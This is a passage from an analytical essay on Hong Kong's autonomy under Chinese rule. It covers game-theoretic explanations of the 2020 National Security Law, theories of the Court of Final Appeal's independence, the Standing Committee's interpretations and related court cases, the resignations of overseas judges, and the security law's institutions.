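| Year | Hong Kong's GDP (billions) | Mainland China's GDP (trillions) | Hong Kong as a share of mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 177 | 1.0 | 18% |
| 2003 | 161 | 1.7 | 10% |
| 2010 | 229 | 6 | 4% |
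| 2015 | 309 | 11 | 3% |
| 2019 | 363 | 14 | 2.5% |
| 2024 | 407 | 19 | 2% |

Hong Kong's share fell because China's economy grew about fourteenfold in dollars between 1997 and 2019, while Hong Kong's roughly doubled. Most of the fall had happened by 2010, a decade before the National Security Law. The share is therefore a fairly crude measure of *b*. It shows that China could lose Hong Kong's output more easily than before, but we can learn little from it about services that only Hong Kong provided.

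The most important of these was raising money. China restricts cross-border capital flows, while Hong Kong has free capital flows, a currency tied to the US dollar and courts that foreign investors know. Reuters reported in 2019 that Chinese companies had raised $64.2 billion worldwide through first-time share sales the previous year, including about $35 billion in Hong Kong and $19.7 billion in Shanghai and Shenzhen combined. By then mainland companies made up nearly three-quarters of the value of Hong Kong's stock market. In November 2019, while protesters were fighting police on university campuses, the Chinese technology company Alibaba raised more than $11 billion there. On this measure the city was at least as useful to Beijing as it had been in 1997.

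These figures are relevant to *a* as well as *b*. Investors who buy shares in Hong Kong care about contracts, dividends and getting their money out, and many may care much less about who can stand for the Legislative Council. If so, Beijing could break the political half of its promise and keep most of the financial benefit, which means a high *a* in the game.

### Two explanations for 2020

Beijing may have intervened in 2020 because the city mattered less, so *b* had fallen too far, or because the threat looked greater. In 2019 huge crowds marched against the government, protesters broke into the legislature, and some appealed to foreign governments for help, all of which would have raised *g*. Both explanations predict a breach at about the time it happened, so the breach alone cannot show which is right.

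Both can also be true. The gain from control has to exceed 46 before Beijing overrides at b = 10, but only 36 at b = 9, so a less valuable city can lose its autonomy over a smaller threat. In 2003, when Hong Kong's economy was about a tenth the size of the mainland's, mass protests led the city's government to shelve a security bill. In 2020, when it was about a fortieth the size, Beijing passed a security law itself. But the unrest in 2019 was also much larger and more violent than in 2003, so this comparison does not separate the two causes either.

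Other evidence could do better:

- **Timing.** If declining value was the main cause, Beijing should have tightened control gradually, whatever was happening on the streets. If the threat was the main cause, the tightening should follow unrest closely. The date of the National Security Law favours the threat.
- **Earlier warnings.** In July 2017, two years before the mass protests, Xi said in Hong Kong that any challenge to the central government's power crossed a "red line". This suggests that Beijing's tolerance had already narrowed for reasons that neither explanation covers well.
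- **What Beijing left alone.** A government that no longer valued the city would have little reason to protect its currency, commercial courts or free movement of capital. Careful protection of these would suggest that *b* was still high in finance.
- **Behaviour after the protests.** The Security Ordinance came in March 2024, when the streets had been quiet for years. That is awkward for an explanation based on a temporary emergency, though less so if Beijing considered the threat permanent.
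- **Macau.** This nearby former Portuguese colony has a very similar basic law and had no comparable protests. Tighter control there in the same years would point to a change in Beijing.

Internal Chinese records would be the most direct evidence, especially any estimate of what officials expected China to lose because of the law. Historians waited decades for the British files on the 1980s talks, and China may never open its own.

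The available evidence suggests that the threat explains the date. It is less clear why Beijing's response was so broad and lasted so long. An expectation that business would carry on regardless (a high *a*) seems at least as plausible a reason as the falling GDP share.

### The Court as an investment

Scholars in Hong Kong were applying similar ideas to the Basic Law well before 2020. In *Basic Law, Basic Politics* (2007), Benny Tai, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, proposed treating the Basic Law as a "constitutional game". The game was meant to combine the approach of lawyers, who usually look for the correct meaning of a constitution, with that of political scientists, who ask why officials and judges understand it in a particular way. In Hong Kong's first decade under Chinese rule, everyone involved in a political dispute made legal arguments, but Tai found that the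 disputes were settled or suppressed more by non-legal means than by legal ones.

The legal scholar Eric Ip developed the most detailed theory in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Constitutionalism Under China* (2012). He set out to explain why the Court of Final Appeal could repeatedly strike down laws when Beijing and its local allies had many ways to punish it, such as amending the Basic Law, cutting its budget or appointing friendlier judges. Yet the city's government had complied with all but one of the Court's rulings that a law was invalid.

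Ip compares the Court to an investment. The regime, meaning Beijing and the city's government, first chooses whether to invest by giving the judges jurisdiction, money and independence and by obeying their rulings. The Court then chooses whether to cooperate, which means keeping its decision within the regime's "zone of tolerance", the range of outcomes that the regime finds more or less equally acceptable. In "prohibited" policy areas, such as the regime's own survival, the zone is very narrow or has no width. In "permitted" areas, it is wide enough for the Court to strike down a law without provoking retaliation.

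If the two sides played only once, a regime that expected the Court not to cooperate would never invest in its independence. Ip gives three reasons why regimes do invest. An independent court has symbolic value, which in Hong Kong meant showing the world and Taiwan that "one country, two systems" was real. The game is also repeated, so judges can earn trust by cooperating on the issues that matter most to the regime. Finally, punishing a court is difficult because officials need to understand the ruling, agree on a response and overcome opposition.

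A case from Singapore shows what happens when judges misjudge which rulings the government will tolerate. In the late 1980s, the country's highest court ordered the release of four people detained without trial on security grounds. The government arrested them again, and within two months parliament had ended most judicial review of such detentions.

Hong Kong's judges were more careful, in Ip's account. They largely deferred to Beijing on sovereignty and political reform but ruled against the government on immigration, police surveillance and many civil rights. Beijing benefited from the Court, which filled gaps in the Basic Law and gave legitimacy to unpopular policies by upholding them. The Court also reassured investors, and Ip cites a 2002 study that found a correlation between its assertions of independence and higher share prices in the city. Punishing the Court would also have risked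 opposition. Business leaders valued it, lawyers were well organised, and in a 2006 poll about 40 per cent of respondents said it should refuse to accept a Standing Committee interpretation, while 21 per cent said it should accept one.

The theory explains Beijing's choices better than it explains the judges' choices. Several judges told Ip that they had no overall strategy for constitutional cases, so they may have just agreed with the government on some matters. A comparison with Macau gives the theory stronger support. According to HKU Law's *New Book* (2019), which presents a later book by Ip, the two cities have nearly identical constitutional frameworks, but Macau's highest court has never challenged the constitutionality of any legislation. Ip attributes the difference to the adverse political consequences of reversing or punishing a court, rather than to the difference between common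 law and civil law. If Ip is right, much the same text gave people protection in Hong Kong but very little in Macau.

### Two interpreters who wanted to avoid a collision

Ip's *Constitutional Competition Between the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal* (2014) treats the Court's relationship with the Standing Committee as a coordination problem. Both bodies could claim to say what the Basic Law meant. The paper argues that they had never clashed openly because both strongly wanted to avoid a constitutional crisis and neither could convince the other that it would always be aggressive.

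In a simple example, again with invented numbers, the Court and the Standing Committee can each press their own reading or give way. If only one presses, it scores 4 and the other scores 2. If both give way, they score 3 each, and if both press, there is a crisis and both score 0. The Court should then press only if it thinks the chance of the Standing Committee pressing is below one in three. The same threshold applies to the Standing Committee, so each side has a reason to be selective about when it presses.

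The real contest was less even than this because the Standing Committee has the last word. *Two Kinds of Unconstitutional Constitutional Interpretations*, a note on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, traces this asymmetry through the city's case law. The balance depended on a crisis being damaging to Beijing. Suppose a crisis becomes much less damaging, so that Beijing scores 2.5 when both sides press. Pressing is now Beijing's better choice whether the Court gives way (4 instead of 3) or presses (2.5 instead of 2), and the Court's best reply is to give way.

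### What the models need to explain 2020

Ip listed four changes that could upset the balance. The regime could tolerate less in permitted areas, it could prohibit more areas, it could have less to lose from punishing the Court, or the Court could retreat of its own accord. Ip also mentioned that top leaders might eliminate rival factions and intervene more. This was a fair description of what could go wrong, written eight years early, but Ip did not estimate how likely any of it was. Ip was optimistic overall, concluding that Hong Kong showed the "entrenchment of Western-style constitutionalism" inside China's borders.

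The models describe a contest over what existing law means and whether Beijing will punish judges for their answers. To account for 2020, they first need to give Beijing another move, which is to write new law. Beijing did this with the National Security Law and gave the most sensitive work to a Security Office outside the courts' jurisdiction, so it did not need to punish the Court or overturn one of its judgments. A court can lose much of its importance in this way even if it keeps its budget, its judges and its power to strike down local laws.

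Protest also needs a different role from the one it has in Ip's theory and Weingast's, where public resistance protects the constitution by making a breach more damaging to the stronger party. In 2019 resistance probably made intervention more damaging to Beijing, but it also gave Beijing a much stronger reason to intervene. In the worked game, the same crowd can lower *a* by signalling trouble later and raise *g* by looking like a threat now. Which effect is larger depends on whether the stronger party needs the crowd's cooperation, and Beijing needed it less than most rulers need their own citizens'.

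The zone of tolerance needs a measure that does not depend on what Beijing eventually did. Otherwise, a researcher could explain any outcome by saying afterward that the areas Beijing took control of, such as elections and the press, had become prohibited. Official speeches and policy papers offer one way to test the idea. The State Council's 2014 claim of "comprehensive jurisdiction" and Xi's 2017 warning both came before the mass protests of 2019, and a researcher could have coded them at the time as a narrowing of the zone. But the researcher could not have learned from either one whether Beijing planned to act through the courts, through the city's legislature or by bypassing both.

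## Court cases and Beijing's interpretations

Since the 1997 handover, the Standing Committee has interpreted the Basic Law five times and the National Security Law once. The state broadcaster CGTN (2022) counts seven because it includes a 1996 ruling on how China's nationality law would apply in the city. The committee appears to have issued no others by early December 2026.

| Interpretation | Who asked | What changed | Who lost |
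|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999, right of abode | Chief Executive | Fewer mainland-born children could live in Hong Kong, and all needed a mainland permit | Children of Hong Kong residents |
| April 2004, electoral reform | Nobody in Hong Kong | Reform could not start without Beijing's agreement | Campaigners for universal suffrage |
| April 2005, Chief Executive's term | Acting Chief Executive | A replacement serves only the rest of the predecessor's term | People who argued for a full five years |
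| August 2011, state immunity | Court of Final Appeal | Foreign states kept immunity even in commercial disputes | An American investment fund |
| November 2016, oaths | Nobody in Hong Kong | Legislators who took the oath improperly lost their seats at once | Six elected legislators |
| December 2022, overseas lawyers | Chief Executive | The Chief Executive and a security committee took over a decision from the courts | Jimmy Lai, a newspaper owner on trial |

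### A claim and a retreat

Under Article 24 of the Basic Law, Chinese citizens born outside Hong Kong to permanent residents have the right of abode, which lets them live in the city permanently. Many residents had children on the mainland. In July 1997 the city's legislature required these children to get a mainland exit permit, which was subject to a quota, and denied the right of abode to those born before a parent had become a permanent resident. Several of the children sued.

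The Court of Final Appeal ruled for the claimants on 29 January 1999. In the leading case, *Ng Ka Ling v Director of Immigration*, the judges also said that Hong Kong's courts could examine acts of the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, and declare them invalid if they breached the Basic Law.

The judges also decided for themselves that they did not have to consult Beijing. The government relied partly on Article 22, which covers entry from the mainland and so arguably concerns the city's relationship with the central authorities. The Court held that no referral was needed because the predominant article in the case was Article 24, which concerns a local matter.

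Mainland law professors who had helped draft the Basic Law accused the Court of usurping the country's highest organ of power, as Lo recounts. The Hong Kong government asked the Court to clarify its judgment, and on 26 February the judges issued a second, short one. They accepted that they could not question the Standing Committee's authority to interpret the Basic Law, or the authority of the Congress or its Standing Committee to do anything "in accordance with the provisions of the Basic Law and the procedure therein". The judges had withdrawn very little, since an act that was *not* in accordance with the Basic Law might still be open to review. Later courts did not pursue this possibility.

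The clarification dealt with the constitutional claim but left the ruling in the children's favour in place. The government estimated that 1.67 million people would gain the right of abode within ten years, equal to about a quarter of the city's population, though critics thought the figure far too high. Elsie Leung, then the justice secretary, told the South China Morning Post that hospitals, schools and housing could not have coped. The Chief Executive, Tung Chee-hwa, asked Beijing to step in. On 26 June the Standing Committee restored both restrictions the Court had struck down and said the Court should have referred the question to it before ruling. The children who had won in January kept their rights, because Article 158 protects earlier judgments.

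Another seventeen mainland-born children, who had come to Hong Kong on visitors' permits and overstayed, won in the Court of Appeal fifteen days before the interpretation but lost in the top court in December. In that case, *Lau Kong Yung*, their lawyers argued that the Standing Committee could interpret the Basic Law only when the Court asked it to. The judges unanimously disagreed. They called the Standing Committee's power "general and unqualified", and held that the June interpretation had been the law since 1 July 1997.

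Danny Gittings, a legal scholar in Hong Kong, later called this a "pre-emptive cringe". The judges could have found this one interpretation lawful without addressing the limits of the Standing Committee's power to interpret the law, but they would still have had to let it stand. Ten months after the first confrontation, rejecting it would have required them to declare an act of the Standing Committee void and rely on the city's government to obey them, when that government had requested the interpretation.

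### The ruling that survived

Chong Fung Yuen was born in Hong Kong in September 1997 while his mainland parents were visiting. Article 24 gives the right of abode to "Chinese citizens born in Hong Kong", but the local immigration law excluded him because neither parent had settled there. The Standing Committee's 1999 interpretation was about children born outside the city, but it included a remark about the drafters' intent for the whole of Article 24 that supported excluding him.

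In July 2001 the Court ruled for the boy, then aged three. It accepted that an interpretation binds Hong Kong's courts on the provision it interprets, but treated the wider remark as not binding. It read the rest of Article 24 by ordinary common law methods and found the words clear, so background documents could not change their meaning. The ruling immediately gave 2,202 children the right of abode.

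The Standing Committee publicly expressed concern but did nothing more. Leung later explained that the government had not asked for another interpretation because a second public rebuke within two years would have seriously damaged the Court's authority, and because officials expected only a few hundred such births a year. Within a decade the number had risen far above that forecast and residents were protesting about crowded maternity wards, but the government responded with administrative measures and left the judgment in place.

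This is probably the best evidence of Beijing's restraint. The judges had set aside the Standing Committee's stated view of an article that the Committee had interpreted only two years earlier, and Beijing did not overrule them.

### Elections

The Court had no part in the second interpretation. The Basic Law's annexes allowed changes to the election rules after 2007 "if there is a need". The Legislative Council and the Chief Executive had to agree to any change first. Changes to the Chief Executive's selection then went to the Standing Committee "for approval", and changes to legislative elections went to it "for the record". Democrats hoped to use this procedure to introduce universal suffrage in 2007 and 2008.

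On 6 April 2004 the Standing Committee added a first step in which the Chief Executive would report on whether change was needed and the Standing Committee would decide. Twenty days later it ruled out universal suffrage for both elections and froze the share of directly elected seats in the legislature at half.

The Hong Kong Department of Justice defended this in a speech published that September. It argued that Beijing already had a role at the end of the process, so there was "no legal reason" why it could not use its power at the beginning. This argument is fair for the Chief Executive's election, where Beijing could refuse approval for any reason, but weaker for the legislature. The department conceded in the same speech that Beijing could apparently refuse to record a change to the legislature only if the change breached the Basic Law. After the interpretation, Beijing could stop reform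 of the legislature before anyone had drafted a bill, on the much looser ground that Hong Kong's "actual situation" did not call for it.

The 2005 interpretation was narrower. Tung resigned halfway through his second term, and the Basic Law sets the Chief Executive's term at five years without an exception for replacements. The city's government had told legislators in 2004 that any new Chief Executive would serve five years. Donald Tsang, the acting leader, still asked Beijing for an interpretation, and the Standing Committee answered that the replacement would serve only the remaining two years. This settled the question before a court could rule on a challenge that a legislator was already planning.

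In August 2014 the Standing Committee used the procedure it had added ten years earlier. After the Chief Executive, Leung Chun-ying, reported that the rules for the 2017 election needed to change, the Standing Committee issued a decision, not an interpretation. Every adult could vote, but a nominating committee modelled on the existing 1,200-member election committee would choose the two or three candidates. Each candidate needed the support of more than half the nominating committee's members, which in practice gave its pro-Beijing majority control over who could stand.

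The decision set off 79 days of street protests. In June 2015 the Legislative Council rejected the plan by 28 votes to 8, after most of its supporters had walked out by mistake. The old committee therefore chose the next Chief Executive, without the open nominations protesters wanted or Beijing's version of universal suffrage. The local veto written into the annexes could still block a change that Beijing wanted, but it could not bring about one that Beijing opposed.

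### The one referral

An American fund, FG Hemisphere, had bought the right to collect more than $100 million that the Democratic Republic of the Congo owed under two arbitration awards. It tried to collect from money that Chinese state companies were due to pay Congo through Hong Kong. Under the common law Hong Kong had inherited, a foreign state could be sued over its commercial dealings. China held that foreign states had absolute immunity.

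In June 2011 the Court of Final Appeal ruled three to two that Hong Kong had to follow China's position. Because the case was about foreign affairs, the judges referred four questions to the Standing Committee before making their judgment final. In August the committee confirmed the majority's view, and the fund lost.

The procedure worked as the drafters had intended, but the majority had already reached the answer Beijing wanted, so the case did not show what the judges would have done if they had disagreed with Beijing's answer.

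### An interpretation before the judgment

On 12 October 2016 two newly elected legislators, Yau Wai-ching and Sixtus Leung, displayed banners reading "Hong Kong is not China" while taking their oaths, and deliberately mispronounced China's name. The council's president rejected the oaths but offered them a second attempt. The government went to court to block the second attempt, arguing that the two had already lost their seats.

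The judge heard the case in early November and reserved judgment. The following Monday, 7 November, the Standing Committee issued an interpretation of Article 104, which requires legislators to swear allegiance. Lo points out that the article has 78 words and the interpretation about 500. Legislators now had to believe sincerely in the oath, and anyone who took it improperly was disqualified and could not retake it.

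Both legislators lost in every court. They argued on appeal that the Standing Committee had amended the Basic Law while claiming to interpret it, and that the new rule should not apply to oaths already taken. In the Court of Appeal, the chief judge called a common law lawyer's views on the validity of such an interpretation "simply quite irrelevant". The Court of Final Appeal refused to hear a further appeal in 2017, relying partly on *Lau Kong Yung*. Chopra, in *Yau Wai Ching v Chief Executive of HKSAR*, suggests that the judges could have applied the interpretation only to future oaths, since Beijing had never before intervened in the middle of a case without a request from the judges. (The 1999 interpretation also fell between two stages of *Lau Kong Yung*, but its target was a judgment that the Court had already given.)

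The trial judge said he would have disqualified the pair under local law anyway. The interpretation therefore mattered more for four other pro-democracy legislators, who had added words to their oaths or read them very slowly. The council had accepted their oaths, but in July 2017 a court applied the interpretation to them too, and they lost their seats.

The Hong Kong Department of Justice routinely reassures people that the Standing Committee interprets laws but does not decide cases. That distinction became very small in 2016. The legal scholar Cora Chan had argued that when an interpretation settles the result of a case, Beijing really holds the power of final adjudication. Sir Anthony Mason, an Australian who sat on the Court of Final Appeal for 18 years, was less worried in 2011, writing that a lot would depend on how often Beijing used its power to interpret, on what subjects and in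 what circumstances. By those criteria, the situation clearly worsened in 2016.

### Masks, bail and a barrister

In October 2019, during the mass protests, the government used a 1922 colonial emergency law to ban face masks at public gatherings. Twenty-four legislators sued. On 18 November, a court held that the emergency law was unconstitutional when invoked on grounds of public danger, and that most of the mask ban was disproportionate.

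A spokesman for the Standing Committee's legal affairs commission replied the next day that only the Standing Committee could decide whether a Hong Kong law complied with the Basic Law. Hong Kong's courts had been deciding this for more than twenty years. The Hong Kong Department of Justice had called this the judges' constitutional duty in the same 2004 issue in which it defended Beijing's electoral rulings, and had compared their work with that of courts in the United States, Canada and Australia. The spokesman's claim did have some support, because the Basic Law never expressly gives the courts this power, as Li (2013) notes in *Constitutional Review in Hong Kong under the ‘One Country, Two Systems’ Framework*.

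Beijing did not issue an interpretation, and it turned out not to need one. The Court of Appeal reversed most of the ruling in April 2020. In December, the Court of Final Appeal upheld both the emergency power and the mask ban, including the ban's application to lawful gatherings.

By then Beijing had enacted the National Security Law. Prosecutors used it to charge Jimmy Lai, founder of the newspaper *Apple Daily*, and a judge released him on bail. The law reverses the usual presumption in favour of bail, so a judge may grant it only if satisfied that the defendant will not continue to endanger national security. In *HKSAR v Lai Chee Ying*, decided on 9 February 2021, the Court of Final Appeal held that the judge had misread this test, and Lai stayed in custody.

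The Court also held that it had no power to decide whether any part of the National Security Law breached the Basic Law or the international human rights covenant that applies in the city. It relied on the clarification of February 1999. The Court could still interpret the law in light of its stated protections for rights. This may soften a clause whose meaning is unclear, but it does not allow the Court to strike down a clause whose meaning is plain.

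Lai then hired a British barrister, Timothy Owen, for his trial. The government objected and lost in every court. On 28 November 2022 the Court of Final Appeal refused to hear the government's appeal, partly because the government had raised national security only at the last moment. The Chief Executive, John Lee, announced that day that he would ask Beijing for an interpretation. The judges postponed the trial to wait for the answer, which came on 30 December.

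*National security law*, by Wong, Lau and Kong, reports that the Standing Committee left the decision on foreign lawyers to the Chief Executive and the city's national security committee. Many people had expected a ban. The courts must now ask the Chief Executive for a certificate on whether a foreign lawyer's involvement raises national security concerns. If a court has not done so, the committee decides, and no court can review its decision. The judiciary said it respected the interpretation. In May 2023 a judge dismissed Lai's challenge to the committee's advice to refuse Owen a visa, ruling that the courts had no jurisdiction over the committee.

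The government went further in June 2026, when it proposed letting the Chief Executive decide what counts as a national security offence (Euronews, *Hong Kong proposes city's leader decide national security offences*, 2026). The justice secretary, Paul Lam, said this certification power would not affect appeals (Ma, *National security certification power won't affect appeals*, 2026). That month the Court of Final Appeal upheld a law against urging people to boycott elections, finding it proportionate (Wong, *Hong Kong's top court rejects challenge to law*, 2026).

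The top court may face a harder case, because in August 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed 11 democrats to appeal their subversion convictions there. The blogger biglychee pointed out in *In the courts* (2026) that Beijing could override the result with an interpretation.

### The judges from overseas

Five judges normally hear a case in the Court of Final Appeal, and one of them usually comes from another common law country. These foreign judges can never outvote the local ones. They have mainly reassured lawyers and investors that the Court still works as they expect.

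Hong Kong had 13 overseas judges in October 2020 and was about to appoint a fourteenth, according to Legislative Council papers (2020). In March 2024 it had nine and had just named a tenth, according to the government's *Appeal judge named* (2024). By October 2026 it had five. A sixth, Terence Arnold of New Zealand, needed only the legislature's approval, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *新西兰退休法官区诺德获荐任 港终院海外法官增至六人* (2026).

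Some of the judges retired or died, but several gave political reasons for leaving:

- **James Spigelman** (Australia) resigned in September 2020 and told an Australian broadcaster that his reasons related to the content of the National Security Law.
- **Lord Reed and Lord Hodge**, the two most senior judges in Britain, resigned in March 2022. Reed said serving British judges could not stay without appearing to endorse a government that had departed from the values of political freedom and free expression.
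- **Lord Collins** (Britain) cited the political situation in June 2024, but said he still had full confidence in the Court's independence.
- **Lord Sumption** (Britain) left at the same time and wrote that the rule of law was "profoundly compromised" in areas the government felt strongly about. He pointed to Beijing's power to reverse the courts, with Lai's barrister as an example, and said many judges had lost sight of their role as defenders of liberty.
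- **Robert French** (Australia) resigned in April 2025. He praised his colleagues' integrity but described the overseas judges' role as "arguably cosmetic".

Other overseas judges left without complaint. Beverley McLachlin of Canada wanted more time with her family, and Lord Phillips cited personal reasons. The Standard's *Fifth foreign judge to quit Hong Kongs final appeal court* (2024) quotes the judiciary's reply that an overwhelming majority of serving and former overseas judges had publicly supported the Court.

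Lord Neuberger, another British judge, said in 2024 that he would stay to support his colleagues and the rule of law. Patrick Keane of Australia has accepted a second three-year term, from April 2026. After Sumption and Collins resigned, Lee said that the departures reflected personal views and that the eight remaining judges still had confidence in the courts, according to JURIST's *Hong Kong Chief Executive confirms overseas judges will continue sitting* (2024). Critics call the use of overseas judges "judge-washing", a term that LawFuel's *Sir Terence Arnold Heads for Hong Kong’s Top Court* (2026) applies to the latest appointment.

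Apart from Sumption, the judges who left for political reasons mostly did not blame their local colleagues. They objected to the laws the Court had to apply and to the government, which their presence might seem to endorse. Judges can apply such laws under such a government without taking instructions from it, so the departures are weak evidence that Hong Kong's judges take instructions. They are better evidence that a respected court can do little about laws made by a higher authority.

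### Few interpretations

Beijing has issued only six interpretations in 29 years, which Albert Chen, a law professor who served on the Basic Law Committee, attributes to restraint. He recalled a former chairman of that committee saying that Beijing would interpret the law only when "forced". Chen had earlier suggested that a convention was developing, under which the Standing Committee would wait for a request from Hong Kong's government or courts. This account fits the events of 2001 well but not those of 2016.

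The rival explanation is that judges avoid rulings that would provoke an override. Ip (2016) observes in *The Politics of Constitutional Common Law in Hong Kong under Chinese Sovereignty* that the Court prevails only if officials refrain from overturning it, so it has to be pragmatic. He counts avoiding referrals to Beijing among the Court's seven core doctrines. Li, who is more sympathetic to Beijing, recommends judicial restraint for much the same reason.

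The number of overrides can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose two cities each record two overrides. In the first, judges give 40 rulings that the central government dislikes, and it overrides two of them. In the second, the central government overrides every such ruling, so judges have learned to give only two.

It is more useful to look at what happened when judges did rule against something Beijing or its appointed government cared about. Four rulings drew open objections from Beijing:

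| Ruling | What happened next |
|---|---|
| January 1999, mainland-born children | Beijing overrode it after five months |
| July 2001, children born in Hong Kong | It stood |
| November 2019, mask ban | Higher courts reversed it |
| November 2022, Lai's barrister | Beijing overrode it after 32 days |

Four cases is a small sample, and someone else might choose a slightly different list. But Beijing overrode two of the four, which makes its intervention look much more common than six interpretations in 29 years would suggest. The only ruling of the four that survived is 25 years old.

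Beijing has also let some rulings against the Hong Kong government stand. The Court struck down a seven-year residence rule for welfare payments in 2013, and in March 2025 it quashed the convictions of three organisers of the city's Tiananmen vigil in a national security case. Judges still have some freedom to rule this way, but they have to guess its limits.

The count also leaves out Beijing's other methods. In 2016 and 2017, removing six legislators took an interpretation and months of litigation. In November 2020 the Standing Committee issued a decision on legislators' qualifications, and the government removed four more the same day without going to court. The committee also uses decisions for routine matters, such as one in June 2026 that gave Hong Kong jurisdiction over its side of a rebuilt border crossing, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026).

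### Is this ordinary parliamentary supremacy?

Defenders of the Standing Committee say that legislatures override courts in many democracies. In Britain, for example, the highest court ruled in 1964 that the government owed compensation to an oil company whose installations British forces had destroyed during the Second World War. Parliament retroactively abolished the right to compensation the following year. Colonial Hong Kong's courts likewise could not strike down an Act of the British Parliament, and the colony's residents had no vote in London.

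The critics therefore need more than the override itself or its retrospective effect to make their case. British voters could remove the Parliament that overruled their judges, but Hong Kong's general public elects none of the city's 36 deputies among the roughly 3,000 in the National People's Congress. Parliament also has to pass a new law openly, while the Standing Committee can avoid the Basic Law's amendment procedure by announcing that the old law always had a different meaning.

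Canada is a closer comparison because it has a written constitution. Its legislatures can override some constitutional rights, but they must say so in the statute, and each override expires after five years unless they renew it. Standing Committee interpretations have no similar limits.

The larger problem with this defence is that it also undermines the promise of fifty years unchanged. Under the traditional British doctrine, no Parliament can bind a later one. If the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee have that kind of supremacy, Beijing acted legally each time it overrode the Court, but the promise could never legally bind them.

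## Laws and security forces after 2019

Before 2020, Beijing mostly changed how Hong Kong worked by interpreting existing law. But on 28 May 2020, the National People's Congress voted 2,878 to 1 to have its Standing Committee draft a new national security law for the city and add it to Annex III of the Basic Law, so that it could take effect without a vote in the Legislative Council.

### From decision to law in 33 days

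After Hong Kong's government shelved its Article 23 security bill in 2003, no Chief Executive tried again before 2020. Albert Chen, in *The National Security Law of the HKSAR*, reports that the Communist Party's leadership decided in late 2019 to act directly. Chen thinks the Standing Committee could have added a law to Annex III without involving the full Congress. But a Congress decision carried the highest authority in the Chinese system, and this one gave a central security agency in Hong Kong a firmer legal basis by expressly providing for it.

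On 30 June the Standing Committee passed the law, and only then consulted the Basic Law Committee and the Hong Kong government before adding it to Annex III. The Chief Executive promulgated it the same day, and it took effect at 11 p.m. Young (2020), in *Introductory Note to the Law of the People's Republic of China*, points out that no earlier law applied through Annex III had contained crimes, punishments and police powers. It was also the first whose draft was kept secret, even from members of the Basic Law Committee, although state media had published a summary ten days before it passed.

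### Crimes and the bodies that pursue them

The official English translation, *The Law of the People's Republic of China on Safeguarding National Security* (2020), published by the Hong Kong government, has 66 articles. They create four crimes:

- **Secession** covers acts meant to separate Hong Kong or any other part of China from the country, "whether or not by force or threat of force".
- **Subversion** requires force, a threat of force or "other unlawful means". It includes seriously disrupting the work of the central or local government in order to subvert state power.
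- **Terrorism** covers violence, arson and sabotage of transport or utilities for political ends. Hong Kong had no general terrorism offence before.
- **Collusion** includes asking a foreign country to impose sanctions on Hong Kong or China.

Leading offenders in secession and subversion face ten years to life in prison. Blocking the entrance to a government office was already illegal, but it may now be subversion if prosecutors can prove that the organiser wanted to subvert state power and that the blockade seriously disrupted the government's work. The law also applies to foreigners who act against Hong Kong from abroad.

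A local Committee for Safeguarding National Security directs policy. Its members are the Chief Executive, who chairs it, and nine other senior officials, including the heads of the police, immigration and customs. Beijing supervises the committee, appoints its secretary-general on the Chief Executive's nomination, and chooses an adviser who attends its meetings. The first adviser, Luo Huining, also headed Beijing's Liaison Office, its main political office in the city. The committee does not have to disclose anything about its work, and no court may review its decisions, although residents can still challenge government planning decisions in court.

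The police have a separate national security department, which can recruit specialists from outside Hong Kong. The Chief Executive appoints its head after consulting Beijing's Security Office. In national security cases, police can tap a telephone with the Chief Executive's permission, without the judge's permission they need for other serious crimes.

Local taxpayers pay for this work through a special fund that is exempt from the ordinary legal limits on spending and staffing. The Legislative Council receives an annual report on the fund but does not vote on it, a substantial exception to the council's power to approve public spending. The government put HK$8 billion (about US$1 billion) into the fund in 2020-21 and reportedly HK$5 billion more two years later, without publishing a detailed breakdown.

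### Beijing's own forces

The Security Office, which Beijing funds and staffs from the mainland, gathers intelligence and oversees the local government's security work. Article 50 of the National Security Law requires its staff to obey Hong Kong's laws. Under Article 60, however, Hong Kong has no jurisdiction over what they do in the course of duty, and local officers may not search their vehicles. Only supervisors on the mainland can hold them to Article 50 for such acts.

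With Beijing's approval, the Security Office can also take over a case if foreign involvement makes it too difficult for Hong Kong, if the local government cannot enforce the law effectively, or if there is a major and imminent threat. The Security Office then investigates, and China's highest prosecuting body and highest court choose who will prosecute and try the defendant under mainland procedure. Beijing did not publicly use this power in the law's first five years.

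Beijing kept control through police, prosecutors and new laws, while the garrison served as a reminder that it could use soldiers if those failed. The garrison did not police the 2019 protests, but in September of that year Reuters reported that foreign diplomats believed the number of Chinese troops in the city had roughly doubled, to between 10,000 and 12,000. In November, soldiers in shorts and T-shirts cleared bricks and barricades from a road near their barracks. Officials said they had not asked for the garrison's help and called the work voluntary. The garrison's commander later said the security law would deter separatists, and the law requires the Security Office to cooperate more closely with the garrison.

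### Trials

Most defendants stay in Hong Kong's courts, but under different rules. The law applies the stricter bail test that kept the newspaper owner Jimmy Lai in custody, and it allows only listed judges to hear these cases. The Chief Executive, who heads the government that is prosecuting, draws up the list but does not pick the judge for a particular trial. Judges serve one-year terms on the list and come off it if they say or do anything that endangers national security. Those who are not renewed keep their ordinary posts.

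Under the National Security Law, the Secretary for Justice can replace the jury with three judges to protect state secrets, to keep jurors and their families safe, or because the case has foreign links. Trials are normally open, but a court may close all or part of one that involves state secrets or public order. The National Security Law prevails over conflicting local laws, and the Standing Committee has the power to interpret it.

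### Removing the opposition from the legislature

Hong Kong was due to elect a new Legislative Council in September 2020. In July, election officials barred 12 pro-democracy candidates, and the next day the Chief Executive, Carrie Lam, postponed the election for a year because of the pandemic. Article 69 of the Basic Law limits the council's term to four years, so in August the Standing Committee extended the sitting council's term by at least one year.

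Four of the barred candidates were sitting legislators: Alvin Yeung, Kwok Ka-ki, Dennis Kwok and Kenneth Leung. On 11 November, the Standing Committee decided that legislators would immediately lose their seats if they supported independence, rejected China's sovereignty, sought foreign interference or otherwise endangered national security. The Hong Kong government announced the same day that all four had lost theirs. Fifteen other pro-democracy members, most of those remaining, said they would resign in protest.

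The Basic Law already had a procedure for removing legislators. Under Article 79, the president of the Legislative Council declares a seat vacant on listed grounds. For a breach of oath, two-thirds of the members present must first vote to censure the member. The council held no such vote on the four legislators.

In March 2021 Beijing replaced the rules for electing the council:

| How members are chosen | Before 2021 | Since 2021 |
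|---|---|---|
| Direct election in geographical districts | 35 | 20 |
| Functional constituencies (professions, industries and other groups) | 35 | 30 |
| Election Committee | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 90 |

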